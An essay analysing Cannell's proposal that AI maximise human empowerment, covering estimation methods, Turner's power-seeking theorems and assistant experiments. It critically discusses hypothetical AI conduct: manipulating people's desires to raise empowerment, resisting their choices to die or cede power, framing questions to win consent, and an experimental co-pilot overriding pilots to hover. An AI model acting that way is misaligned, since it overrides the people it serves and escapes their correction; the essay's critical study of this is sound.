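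A fixed cutoff creates its own errors. An AI with a horizon of exactly one year would treat a loan due in 366 days as free money. One of Cannell's commenters thought the cutoff might have to change with the situation, which would be hard to build. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest maximising empowerment over several scales at once, but someone would still have to weigh the next hour against the next decade. Cannell mentions matching the AI's patience to the person's. This is sensible, but the AI would then also have to learn how patient she is.

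Some evidence suggests that a short horizon can stand in for a longer one. In the maze, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells, including those more than ten steps away. Salge and colleagues describe later studies that found similar patterns in other simulated worlds. But the pattern fails when something important lies just beyond the horizon, and they say nobody has worked out in general when it holds.

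### What everyone else will do

A person's influence also depends on how other people act. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, and flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. If the AI measures each of two residents' control by assuming the other leaves their switch alone, each has 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits over a lamp with only two states. If it assumes the other flips their switch at random, neither can control the lamp and the total is zero. Salge and colleagues report that in simulations with several agents, one agent's empowerment could sometimes rise only if another's fell, while in other cases all the agents did well by pursuing their own.

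A person's empowerment also depends on how the AI will respond to them. If it will carry out any of sixteen different commands, this adds up to 4 bits to their empowerment, but if it will ignore their commands, this adds nothing. Cannell argued in the discussion under his essay that an AI truly seeking someone's empowerment would want to give them power over itself. The formula implies this only if the AI's model of the world includes its own future behaviour and doesn't assume that it will go on doing what it had planned.

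### What the repairs cost

Choosing world states over sensor readings, or using a fixed horizon, doesn't require the AI to know anything about the particular person, though a fixed horizon may be a poor one. To handle the scrambled buttons, the AI needs a model of what she knows. For the cryptocurrency, the fraudulent email and the loose cable, it needs a model of what she can do, and for the light switches, it needs a model of what she cares about.

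After these repairs, the objective is no longer short. It may still be learnable, because an AI that lives among people will need to predict what they know and can do anyway, as Cannell expects. Both are questions of fact, and the AI can check its answers by watching people or asking them. The light switches are a more serious problem for his proposal, because the AI must know something about human values to decide how much an operation matters compared with a lamp.

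### Calculating it exactly

Even after the designers settle all this, the AI still needs the right probabilities. Suppose a man takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad. An AI that only watches him will find that his umbrella predicts wet streets and could conclude that he controls the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore require probabilities for what would happen if something outside the system set the agent's actions. An AI can't set a person's actions without taking control of that person, so it must infer most of these probabilities from its general knowledge.

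With a complete table of probabilities, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity in four steps:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Score each sequence a by how much its outcomes differ from the average: d(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], where p(s) is the overall probability of outcome s at present.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
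4. Take the average of the scores as the estimate of empowerment, and repeat from the second step until it stops changing.

On the open grid with two moves, each of the 25 sequences starts with a probability of 0.04. Five of them end at the starting cell, which therefore has a probability of 0.2, so each of the five scores 2.32 bits. Only one sequence ends two cells north, and it scores 4.64 bits. The third step of the round multiplies the probability of each of the five by 5 and that of the northward sequence by 25. After rescaling, the five have a probability of 1/65 each and the northward sequence has 1/13. All 13 cells are now equally likely, and the estimate has reached its maximum of 3.70 bits after one round. When actions have uncertain results, reaching the maximum usually takes more rounds.

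The table is the largest part of the computation, because it has a row for every sequence and a column for every reachable cell. For ten steps, it has about two billion entries.

### Counting what one can reach

When nothing happens by chance, counting reachable states avoids this heavy computation. Twenty steps on the open grid lead to only 841 cells. This advantage disappears when the world contains many independent things. Adding the twenty lamps to the grid would multiply the number of states by about a million.

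Counting reachable states also includes outcomes that depend on luck rather than control. Suppose a fruit machine shows one of 1,000 equally likely combinations, and a man can either play once or walk away. He can end up in 1,001 different states, so counting gives him 9.97 bits. But he controls only whether to play, which is 1 bit, so an AI that counted states would overestimate how much the machine empowers him.

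Salge and colleagues describe a compromise for longer horizons. The computer examines all short sequences, keeps those that add most to the agent's empowerment, and extends only these. On the grid, it could keep one two-step sequence for each of the 13 cells and extend each in 25 ways, so it would examine 325 four-step sequences instead of 625. The reduction grows with the horizon, but the method can discard a sequence that looks useless at first even though it would have led somewhere valuable.

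### Hands, wheels and noise

Another problem is that human movements vary continuously. If a person could turn a dial to any position with perfect precision, and the world responded just as precisely, each position would be a separate outcome, and her empowerment would be infinite. The calculation gives a finite answer only if it includes some noise, such as the trembling of her hand.

Dividing positions into bins keeps empowerment finite but can create false differences between positions. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves 0.2 in either direction along a line, and the computer rounds the agent's position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The agent therefore seems more empowered at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

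A faster approach assumes that the outcome is proportional to the action, plus bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. For a single dial, this gives

E = ½ log₂(1 + P/N),

where P measures how strongly the agent can act and N measures the noise. With several dials, the computer first separates their combined effect into independent channels and then divides the available strength among them in the best way. This takes little time even when there are many dials. But the answer depends on P and N. If P/N is 15, the agent has 2 bits. If the designers assume that its movements are twice as precise, N falls to a quarter and the agent has 2.97 bits. Salge and colleagues admit that they limit P in this particular way because it makes the problem solvable, and that other limits would probably suit real robots better.

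In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021) removed the need to know the proportions beforehand. Their program learns the proportions from recorded movements, and translates complicated observations such as camera images into a form for which the assumption roughly holds. They still assume that such a translation exists, and that the recordings include enough movements for the program to find it.

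### Guessing the action from the result

Learning systems can also estimate empowerment with a guessing game. One neural network picks actions, and a second network sees the result and guesses which action caused it. The easier the actions are to guess, the more the agent's choices must have made a difference. In symbols,

I(A; S) ≥ E[log₂ q(A | S) − log₂ p(A)],

where q is the probability that the second network gives to the true action, p is the probability with which the first network picked it, and E on the right stands for an average. The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, which means that a bad guesser makes it too low but never too high, apart from sampling error. Mohamed and Rezende applied this method to empowerment in 2015.

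With four equally likely buttons and a perfect guesser, the bound is 2 bits. If the guesser gives the right button a probability of only 70% each time, the bound falls to 1.49 bits, although the buttons haven't changed. The method doesn't need a table of every action sequence, but it needs many examples and a lot of training. Zhao and colleagues say that such estimates are often biased and unstable. In their tests, their method and two variational methods all learned to keep a ball near the middle of a box, where it has the most freedom to move. Only their method consistently learned to balance a pendulum upright, where empowerment is highest because gravity helps the pendulum reach other positions.

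These programs could try out actions for themselves. A guesser trained on a woman's past behaviour, however, will be least accurate about the things she could do but never has, so the AI may undervalue her unused options.

The scrambled buttons are a problem here too. If the guesser has worked out the secret key, it can tell from the drink which button the woman pressed, and the bound is 2 bits. But the AI's ability to decode her actions doesn't show that she can choose her drink. To measure whether she can, the designers would have to restrict the guesser to what she knows.

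In a contrastive estimate, the network is given an action and a set of possible results, only one of which followed from it, and has to pick the right one. This is often easier to learn than guessing the action without a set of options. But in the standard form of the method, the estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of results in the set. With 1,024 results, the limit is 10 bits, so a person with 12 bits of empowerment and a person with 20 could get the same estimate. Raising the limit by one bit means doubling the number of results, and measuring the twenty light switches would take more than a million. The source of the wrong results also matters, because a network can easily reject results that have nothing to do with the situation.

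### Perfect learners

Some recent theory concerns what empowerment would mean for an ideal agent with unlimited computation. AIXI is one such agent, which nobody could build. It considers every world that a computer program could describe, updates the probability of each as it learns, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI, a more learnable relative, predicts its own future actions instead of searching every possible plan.

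Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, add a term to Self-AIXI's objective that penalises the difference between the policy it predicts for itself and the best possible policy. They then derive

variational empowerment = empowerment − policy difference.

As the agent learns, the difference shrinks to zero, and they conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment. They take this to mean that an AI could seek power both to get more reward and because it has a built-in drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open. For example, it would prefer a region with many options to one with few, even if both gave the same short-term reward.

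The equation doesn't support a claim this strong. When the policy difference reaches zero, the variational estimate equals the true empowerment, but the true empowerment needn't be high. An agent in a locked cell with nothing to do could learn the best policy perfectly and still have zero bits of empowerment. The derivation also seems to treat a guess about which actions led to an outcome as if it were a rule for choosing actions before the outcome is known. The paper is purely theoretical, with no experiments to test whether such agents would seek out options. And because it is about an agent's own empowerment, it doesn't help an AI work out what another agent knows or can do.

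David Abel's work on plasticity is more useful here because it covers influence in both directions. If a woman and an AI interact only with each other, her influence on the AI is the same as the AI's responsiveness to her. So the AI can't give her power over itself without being affected by what she does.

Abel's result that no agent can have the most empowerment and the most plasticity at once also explains what is wrong with the echo command. When the game only repeats what the woman types, her actions determine everything she sees, so she learns nothing new from the screen that could change her mind. An AI that measured only her influence would give this game a high score, but if it also measured her plasticity, it would find none.

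## Does maximising a person's empowerment serve what the person wants?

Even an AI that could measure a woman's empowerment perfectly would aim to give her options, while she wants particular things, such as friends, children or a quiet life. Cannell thinks that over a long enough time, giving her options and giving her what she wants are equivalent.

### The convergence claim

In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell put this claim as a formula:

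f(Σₜ βᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σₜ βᵗ V(wₜ)) as β → 1.

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is how much the person values that state, and P is how much power it gives her. The planner f finds the course of action that maximises the total it is given. The discount factor β sets how much less a later benefit counts. With β = 0.9 per year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 35% of its full value, and with β = 0.99 it counts for about 90%. The claim is that for a very patient person, the plan that brings the most power is nearly the same as the one that brings the most of what she values. Cannell expects this to hold for a wide class of values and roughly human levels of patience.

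He also argues that because people's values drift, any forecast of what a woman will want in fifty years is likely to be wrong. He thinks maximising her power amounts to planning for all the values she might have by then.

The formula fails even in a very small world. Suppose a traveller must choose between a road to a cabin and a road to a port, and she can't come back from either. At the port, she can stay or take a boat to any of seven islands, where she must remain. The port gives her eight possible futures, or 3 bits of power, while the cabin and the islands each give her 0 bits. A planner that maximises her power takes her to the port and keeps her there for ever, but if she wants to live on one of the islands, she should sail there from the port.

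These two plans still differ if she is more patient, and she loses more by staying in port. If each year on the island is worth 1 to her, a life there is worth 10 when β is 0.9 and 100 when β is 0.99.

Cannell admits that the convergence holds only for some values, and that it clearly fails for someone who wants to die. The traveller's case suggests that it also fails for a much larger group, anyone who wants to arrive somewhere and stay. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Cannell gives Byrnes a more careful version of the claim, in which maximising power now serves the goals that a person pursues some time later. An AI that followed this version would correctly send the traveller to the port first, but it would have no rule for when to let her leave.

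### What Turner and colleagues proved

Cannell refers to theorems that support the convergence. Most theorems of this kind build on the work of Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent in a world with a finite number of states, each of which gives a fixed reward. They define the agent's power in state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

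γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for the current state, and V*(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent can collect starting there. E is an average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the cabin has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the port has a POWER of 8/9, the average of the highest of eight such numbers.

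POWER measures how well an agent could do, averaged over goals, while empowerment measures how much the agent's actions determine the outcome. Doubling the number of options always adds one bit of empowerment. Going from one option to two adds 0.17 to POWER, but going from four to eight adds only 0.09.

Turner and colleagues also show that empowerment can miss control over what happens along the way. Suppose a man has two places to spend the afternoon and two places to spend the night. If his choice for the afternoon also determines where he spends the night, he has 1 bit of empowerment over two steps. If he can choose them separately, his POWER is higher, but his empowerment is still 1 bit because the formula counts only where he ends up.

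Turner and colleagues' theorem compares two actions, such as taking one or other of the two roads. It requires that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, so that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. The agent must also have no other way to reach either set. If the rewards of any reward function are then shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions make the road to the larger set optimal as make the other road optimal. A related result for extremely patient agents compares only the states, or cycles of states, where an agent can stay for ever. Both results assume that the agent plans perfectly and always knows which state it is in.

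"At least as many" is a much weaker claim than "almost all". For a patient traveller at the crossroads with random independent rewards, the best of the nine final places is behind the port road eight times out of nine, but it is the port itself only one time in nine. The plan that maximises power therefore has the same first move as the plan that maximises reward in eight-ninths of cases, but the two plans match completely in only one-ninth.

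Even the first move that gives an agent the most POWER can be the wrong one for most goals. In another example from the same paper, one action leads to a state with access to three final states, and another leads more directly to two of those three. The first action gives the agent more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of goals, because the second reaches two of the final states sooner.

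### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem says that agents pursuing their own goals tend to pass through states with many options, and they then use those options. Cannell needs something close to the converse, that a helper that steers a person toward such states without knowing her goals will get her what she wants. An agent in Turner and colleagues' world leaves the port when its rewards make leaving worthwhile, but a helper that maximises only the person's options has no such reason to let her leave.

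To establish Cannell's claim, someone would have to prove a similar result for empowerment instead of POWER, and for people who plan imperfectly. It would also have to cover people's actual values rather than all shuffled versions of them.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises the use of shuffled values. He is writing about whether AI systems would seize power, but his criticism applies here too. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Turner and colleagues themselves note that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others. Human values might converge on power more strongly than shuffled ones would, since nearly everyone benefits from health and money, or they might converge less, and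 we can't tell which from the theorem.

Thorstad also describes a region called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled reward functions favour going in. If a sensible agent would see these states as much alike, as one could reply, then the number of states no longer shows what the agent prefers. An AI that counts a person's options has the same problem, so it could rank twenty light switches above an operation.

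Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help someone achieve a goal and what they would do to get that help. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, people like to have more options, but there are things they won't do or give up to get them.

### What a bit is worth

Suppose a woman's savings would pay for any one of eight training courses next year. If all eight are equally available, she has 3 bits of empowerment over what she studies. If she spent some of the money on a trip to her sister's wedding, she could choose from only four of the courses, which is 2 bits. An AI that maximises her empowerment would therefore oppose the trip, however much she wants to go.

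Byrnes calls it "cashing in" when people give up power to get what they want, and he thinks the whole value of the future lies in what they get for it. A commenter on Cannell's essay gave the examples of tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Both groups accept fewer options for a while because they want to commit to something. Empowerment also conflicted with what the person wanted in a lunar lander game, where an assistant that gave empowerment too much weight kept the craft hovering when the pilot wanted to land.

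The AI's designers could let it weigh the trip against the lost bit. If the trip is worth v to the woman and they set a price of λ per bit, the AI should support it when

v > λ × (3 − 2).

If the trip is worth 600 euros to her beyond what she pays for it, the AI will support it at a price of 400 euros per bit and oppose it at 800. The definition of empowerment doesn't determine the price, which depends on how much she cares about having a choice of courses. The price also can't be the same for every bit. Going from two courses to one removes 1 bit of empowerment, as does going from eight to four, but she might mind it much more. She might also not mind it at all if the remaining course is the one she wants.

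POWER falls more when she loses one course out of two than when she loses four out of eight, which seems more sensible. But it still averages over goals she doesn't have. To replace this average with her own goals, the AI would need the model of her values that Cannell hoped to avoid.

### Is spending really conversion?

Cannell argues that most examples of people spending power are exchanges of one kind of power for another. Money spent on an evening with friends becomes social influence, and the submarine tourist gains knowledge and a good story to tell. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real exception.

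He is right that a narrow measure can count an exchange as a loss. The woman's sister might lend her money in a difficult year or introduce her to an employer, and an AI that counted only courses would miss this. But the argument gives the AI an odd reason to support the trip. If the wedding removes 1 bit of her empowerment and adds 0.4 through stronger family ties, while a business conference that weekend removes 1 bit and adds 1.5, the AI would send her to the conference. It would also see little point in a visit to her dying father, who can't help her and won't remember that she came.

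### Learning the short-term values separately

Cannell's main reply is that the AI would use empowerment only for the distant future and rely on a learned model of human values for the near future. He thinks near-term wants are much easier to model, and that no long-term value ever favours using up empowerment to get what the person wants. The AI could also discount the future at the same rate as the person.

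This would probably save the dinner and perhaps the wedding. But the AI still has to weigh dinners against bits, so it needs to know how many bits a dinner is worth. And even in the long term, people want more than options. The traveller's wish to spend forty years on an island is long-term, and it requires her to give up all her other options. Byrnes gives the example of trust and friendship. A system of automatic contracts might one day coordinate people better than friendship does, and an AI that maximised power might replace friendship with contracts. Byrnes would still want the feeling of friendship to survive into the distant future. Dividing wishes into short-term and long-term doesn't separate what people value for itself from what they value as a means.

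Cannell has a better argument for using empowerment over long periods. An AI that plans decades ahead from a detailed model of a person's values will accumulate errors. When it compares thousands of plans, it has probably overestimated the value of the one that looks best, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. Keeping her options open protects her against such mistakes. This is a good reason for an AI to value options when it is unsure what she will want. But the reason gets weaker as the AI learns more about her, and doesn't apply when she has made up her mind.

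Byrnes suspects that an AI with a good enough model of what people value would not need a separate empowerment objective. An AI whose goal was human flourishing could work out that people usually need power to flourish, just as parents who want their child to be happy teach her to read without aiming to maximise her options.

### A date for handing over power

Cannell also suggests having the AI maximise humanity's empowerment at a fixed date. In his example the date is 2048, by which time AI has made it possible to copy human minds into computers on a large scale. The AI would have no preference about how people used their power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that an AI with this fixed goal wouldn't have the specific problem he had raised.

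The date works because it makes the AI, too, treat power as a means. Without a date, an AI that always wants people to have power later never wants them to be free to use it now, because they might use it up. Byrnes observes that "later" then never arrives, even at the end of the universe.

But the date only limits how long the objection applies. Until 2048, the AI would treat any spending that lowered the final total as a loss. A woman who is seventy in 2026 would be ninety-two before the AI stopped counting her spending this way. The AI would also have no reason to preserve people's power after that date, unless its measure of empowerment extended far enough beyond it. Cannell therefore proposes replacing the single date with a continuous schedule and adding learned short-term values and a learned rate of patience. This is more humane, but it again requires the AI to know how much each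 person's present wishes should count against their later options.

### Why the AI might change what people want

The AI could also avoid the loss from the wedding by making the woman stop wanting to go. Cannell says that an AI seeking someone's empowerment has no incentive to change that person's long-term goals, because it would be maximising the person's ability to achieve them, whatever they were. This is correct for the woman's empowerment at a single moment. Changing her goals wouldn't change the result, because the formula takes a maximum over everything she could do and doesn't refer to what she wants.

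It stops being correct once the AI adds up her empowerment over several years, because what she wants this year affects what she can do next year. If she has 3 bits now and goes to the wedding, she will have 2 next year, for a total of 5. If the AI talks her out of wanting to go, she will have 3 both years, for a total of 6. The AI gains one bit by changing her mind, even if it tells her only true things. The difficulty of telling advice from manipulation then matters a great deal, because the AI has a standing reason to push her towards wanting whatever keeps her empowerment high.

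Charlie Steiner, one of Cannell's commenters, compared people's changing values to water running downhill. Each change follows from what the person wants at the time, so people who start with different values can end up with different ones, as water from different hills can end up in different ponds. The pursuit of power is like the ocean, and the trouble is that too many rivers lead to it. A kind person, a sadist and a machine that wants only paperclips would all end up wanting power for its own sake, and nobody could tell from the result what each had originally wanted.

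Cannell answered that outcomes should instead diverge from a common source, because agents with different bodies, knowledge and circumstances take different paths to power, and empowered people would use their power differently. He added that evolution had a single objective, reproductive fitness, and still produced creatures with very varied values. But evolution is slow and imprecise, and human love and play survive partly because it never optimised us very thoroughly. A much more powerful optimiser might remove whatever didn't serve its objective. Byrnes expects that an AI that was very good at maximising power would find the cases where friendship or beauty reduced power, and change people's desires in just those cases.

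Byrnes also imagined an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give someone on Tuesday or brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that she gathered more herself from Tuesday onwards. Both could raise her empowerment for the rest of her life, and Byrnes didn't see how the formula would favour giving her resources. Cannell replied that an AI far more capable than she is could create wealth for her more effectively than it could turn her into someone who creates it.

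That may be true, but the AI could both make the gift and remove her wish to give. Suppose the gift raises her empowerment from 3 bits to 4, and she would then give enough away to return to 3. Without the wish to give, she would stay at 4. The better the AI is at creating wealth, the more she has to give away, so the gift can increase the AI's reason to change her.

### Keeping the person the same

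Cannell answers much of this by arguing that the AI has to preserve the identity of the person it empowers, because if it turned her into someone else, it would no longer be empowering her. He would add a cautious model of what counts as human, which he thinks any successful approach to alignment needs anyway.

Steiner thought this a reasonable way to build the AI, but warned that in maximising a person's power it would treat her identity as a constraint to work around. Suppose the AI counts someone as the same person as long as she keeps at least 90 of 100 traits. It could then change the ten that most limit her power, which might include her generosity, her loyalty to an unsuccessful brother and her love of long holidays. The AI would still count her as the same person, even though she had lost much of what she cared about.

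A stricter test would also block changes that she wanted, and a count of traits doesn't show which changes she would accept.

Cannell partly concedes the point, writing that an AI devoted only to our empowerment might eventually "strip away some of our human values", though not most of them. He also thinks that if such an AI served only a narrowly defined group of people, it might try to end reproduction, since children take up so many resources. He thinks the values that conflict most with power are the most likely to drift anyway. Byrnes replies that these same values determine what kind of future people will have, and that we care whether they change in ways we would recognise as ours or simply disappear.

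### Refusing power

Some people want less power. A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagined living a full life for five hundred years with an empowerment-maximising AI and then deciding to die. Cannell agreed that if the AI maximised only that person's empowerment, its objective would always count against this choice. He added that the person might by then be powerful enough that the AI's objective no longer affected them, and that an AI maximising the empowerment of all humanity might accept some such deaths because they would hardly change the total.

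The commenter didn't find this reassuring. If people have to overpower or bargain with the AI to get something they may legitimately want, it isn't accepting correction from them. The AI would resist any reduction in a person's empowerment, not just death.

Cannell defends the conclusion that an AI maximising a person's empowerment would prevent their suicide. He imagines Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a tumour in his brain. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and even afterwards he would probably choose a cure over death. Cannell therefore thinks that an AI would also prevent suicide if it followed the values people would have after learning and thinking much more. He counts this agreement in favour of empowerment.

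The example is convincing for Bob, whose wish comes from an illness that the AI could cure. But Cannell reaches his conclusion by considering what Bob would want, which is not part of the empowerment formula. The formula would give the same result for a patient in the last weeks of an incurable disease. Another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia and that it can be the moral choice.

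Milder refusals of power are much more common, and Bob's story doesn't help with them. For example, a gambler asks his brother to look after his bank card, a founder hands her company to the staff, or a judge retires early to grow vegetables. One of Cannell's commenters noted that people may also refuse power because they expect it to corrupt them or want others to have it. An AI with a long horizon could approve of the gambler's plan, since he might end up with more options if it works, but the judge has fewer options and prefers having fewer.

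The commenter who asked about death also proposed that the AI describe what it could do to empower someone and then ask whether she wanted it. This would let the judge retire. But an AI that maximised empowerment would still have a reason to phrase the question so that she said yes, so the requirement to get permission would have to take priority over maximising empowerment.

### Preserving agency instead of maximising power

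*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI designed to do what people intend would have a similar incentive, because it could make its work easier by giving people simpler and more predictable intentions. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't. In the paper's simulations, an AI could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations are simple, so they show that this could happen but not how likely it is.

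They propose that the AI evaluate each action a by adding two terms, its estimate of how well the action satisfies the person's intent and a separate score for her agency. For one person, the agency score is

K(a) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(a) × f(gᵢ after a).

Each gᵢ is a goal that would contribute to her well-being, and f measures how valuable and achievable it is. U is 1 if the action leaves the goal at least as good as before. Otherwise, U is ζ, a penalty chosen by the designers. The penalty is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from offsetting the loss of another.

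The formula doesn't quite achieve this. Suppose a woman has two goals worth 5 each, so doing nothing scores 10. An action that raises one to 11 and reduces the other to 1 would score 12 without a penalty. With ζ = −2 it scores 11 − 2 = 9, so the AI rejects it. But an action that raises one goal to 11 and destroys the other scores 11 + 0 = 11, so the AI accepts it. The penalty multiplies what remains of a goal, so it disappears when nothing remains. Applying it to the size of the loss would fix this.

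Mitelut and colleagues also need the AI to know which goals contribute to a person's well-being and how large each penalty should be. They admit that calculating the effects on everyone's future goals would be extremely hard, and suggest that an AI could begin by checking its proposals against a list of basic rights, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Such a list is cruder than a measure in bits, but it avoids much of the trouble that arises when people use up their options. A right to leave one's country forbids the AI to lock the traveller in the port but doesn't oblige her to travel. If the rights limit only what the AI may do to people, the AI has no reason to object when they use up options themselves. It would have to leave the woman free to study or go to the wedding, but it couldn't work out from the list alone how to help her do either.

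## What assistants built to empower people have done

A list of rights doesn't tell an assistant how to be useful. Some researchers use empowerment for that purpose, as one part of an objective, without claiming that it covers everything people want. The designers choose a task, decide whom to help and what counts as an option, and add the resulting measure to whatever else they can specify. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the objective as

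reward = R + c × E,

where E is an estimate of the person's empowerment, R covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight that the designers set.

This intermediate position requires much less of empowerment than Cannell does. The measure only has to work better than the alternatives in the task at hand, so it doesn't matter that the formula can rank twenty lamps above an operation if the task involves neither. Researchers have tested whether the measure works better on grids, in games and in a program editor.

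### Helping without knowing the goal

The usual alternative to empowering a person is goal inference, in which an assistant watches what the person does, guesses their goal and helps them reach it. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go.

Goal inference worked best when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was right. In that case, it freed a person in the middle of the grid in all 100 trials, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded in 55% of trials when the true goal wasn't among the candidates, and in 50% when every square was a candidate. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps. Goal inference failed when the assistant mistakenly put a block on the true goal. The person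 then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information.

Training a helper on the goal itself doesn't always make it more useful, though. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase a "leader's" choice, roughly the number of states it could reach. In one game, two players had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's choice became about as useful as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from three pursuers, and helpers trained on the leader's choice protected it better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers suspect this is because catches are too rare to learn from easily, while the leader's choice changes at every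 step. If so, empowerment can be a useful training signal even when the designers know the goal.

An assistant that estimates empowerment poorly can do worse than one that acts at random. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) added more blocks to the grid task, and the method from *AvE* then did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They also tested assistants in a cooking game, with a program trained by imitation in place of the human cook. In a cramped kitchen, their own assistant, which estimates empowerment differently, scored 91, a random one 69, a version of goal inference 39 and the *AvE* method 5. Across three kitchens, their assistant beat the random one by 21% to 40%. These comparisons come from the designers of the winning method.

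### Hovering, and a blocked corridor

Du and colleagues also tested their method on 20 people playing a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. A co-pilot could override their controls and received a reward for landing in the right place, although it couldn't see where that was. With this reward alone, people landed successfully in 17% of attempts. With a small empowerment bonus added, they landed in 33%, because the co-pilot kept the craft slow and steady. But when the weight on the bonus was too high, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

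This is arguably a tuning fault, since a weight of 0.001 on empowerment nearly doubled the success rate. Suppose landing earns 100 points more than running out of time, and hovering until then collects 1,000 extra units of empowerment. The co-pilot should hover if each unit is worth more than 0.1 points and land if it is worth less, so the designers only have to keep the weight below 0.1.

But they can find the limit only if they know that the pilot wants to land. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and counted how often simulated pilots landed successfully. Without the reward for landing, any weight above zero would have given the co-pilot a reason to hover, because landing ends the game and the bonus.

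Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar failure on a grid. Their helper learned to hold a door open for the leader if it looked enough steps ahead. In another layout, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. With some short horizons, the helper blocked the entrance, because the leader could reach fewer cells from inside the corridor. With a horizon of twelve steps, it kept clear. They also ran the *AvE* method with every horizon from one to twelve steps. The *AvE* helper opened the door only with horizons of two to five steps and left the corridor free only with one or two, so only a two-step horizon worked in both layouts.

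The blocked corridor looks like a tuning fault. The leader can walk back out, so a helper that plans further ahead would calculate that going in reduces the leader's options only slightly. The hovering is a fault in the objective itself, because a landed craft can't take off again and so has fewer options than one in the air, however long the horizon. Designers can therefore expect a longer horizon to fix cases where people can undo their choice, but not cases where they want to finish something or settle down. The objective needs another term for those cases, as it had in the lander game.

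### What the assistants measured

On the grid, Du and colleagues could calculate empowerment directly, by simulating 1,000 runs and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. The other assistants used substitutes. The lander's co-pilot simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how much their end points varied. This is fast enough to use while somebody is playing, but gusts of wind that scattered the craft would also raise the measure, even though they gave the player no more control.

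In the apple and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured how unpredictable the leader's next move was. Suppose a woman at a crossroads is lost and equally likely to take any of four roads. Her next move has 2 bits of uncertainty. If she knows her way and takes one road 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it has only 0.24 bits. An assistant using this measure would score higher when she was lost. This problem didn't show up in the games because the leader was already a competent player, and was mostly unpredictable when it had several good moves. The researchers also calculated the uncertainty directly from the leader's program, which no assistant could do for a person.

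Myers and colleagues use "effective empowerment", the information that a person's actual choices carry about later states. This measure drops the maximum from the original formula, so the assistant can learn it from observed behaviour, but it doesn't count options that people never use.

They also proved a link between this measure and what people want, which they believe is the first of its kind:

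√E ≤ (β/e) × J.

E is the person's effective empowerment, J is their average reward over many possible goals, β measures how reliably they choose better actions, and e is about 2.72. If E is high, J can't be very low. This result partly supplies the theorem that Cannell's convergence claim needs, because it concerns empowerment and allows for people who plan imperfectly.

However, the guarantee is weak. It requires a long horizon, and it averages over goals spread evenly across everything a person could want, so it doesn't ensure anything for someone with a particular goal. For the same E, it also gets weaker as β rises, meaning as people get better at pursuing their goals. If E is 4, J must be at least 5.4 when β is 1, but only 0.54 when β is 10. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant shouldn't stop a couple from having a child just because they would give up many holiday options.

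### Finishing a programmer's line

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as someone types. Such assistants often start well, then guess what the programmer wants and write a long passage that the programmer has to fix. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write only the predictable part and stop before the programmer's next real decision.

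To find that point, they took finished programs, cut each one off at a random place and had a language model estimate how likely the continuation was. The training example ended just before the combined probability fell below a cutoff. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The combined probability is 0.85 after three pieces and 0.34 after four. With a cutoff of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. The researchers didn't give the language model the problem the program was meant to solve, so it couldn't use the programmer's goal in its estimates.

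The connection with empowerment is an inequality,

I(next piece; later text) ≤ H(next piece).

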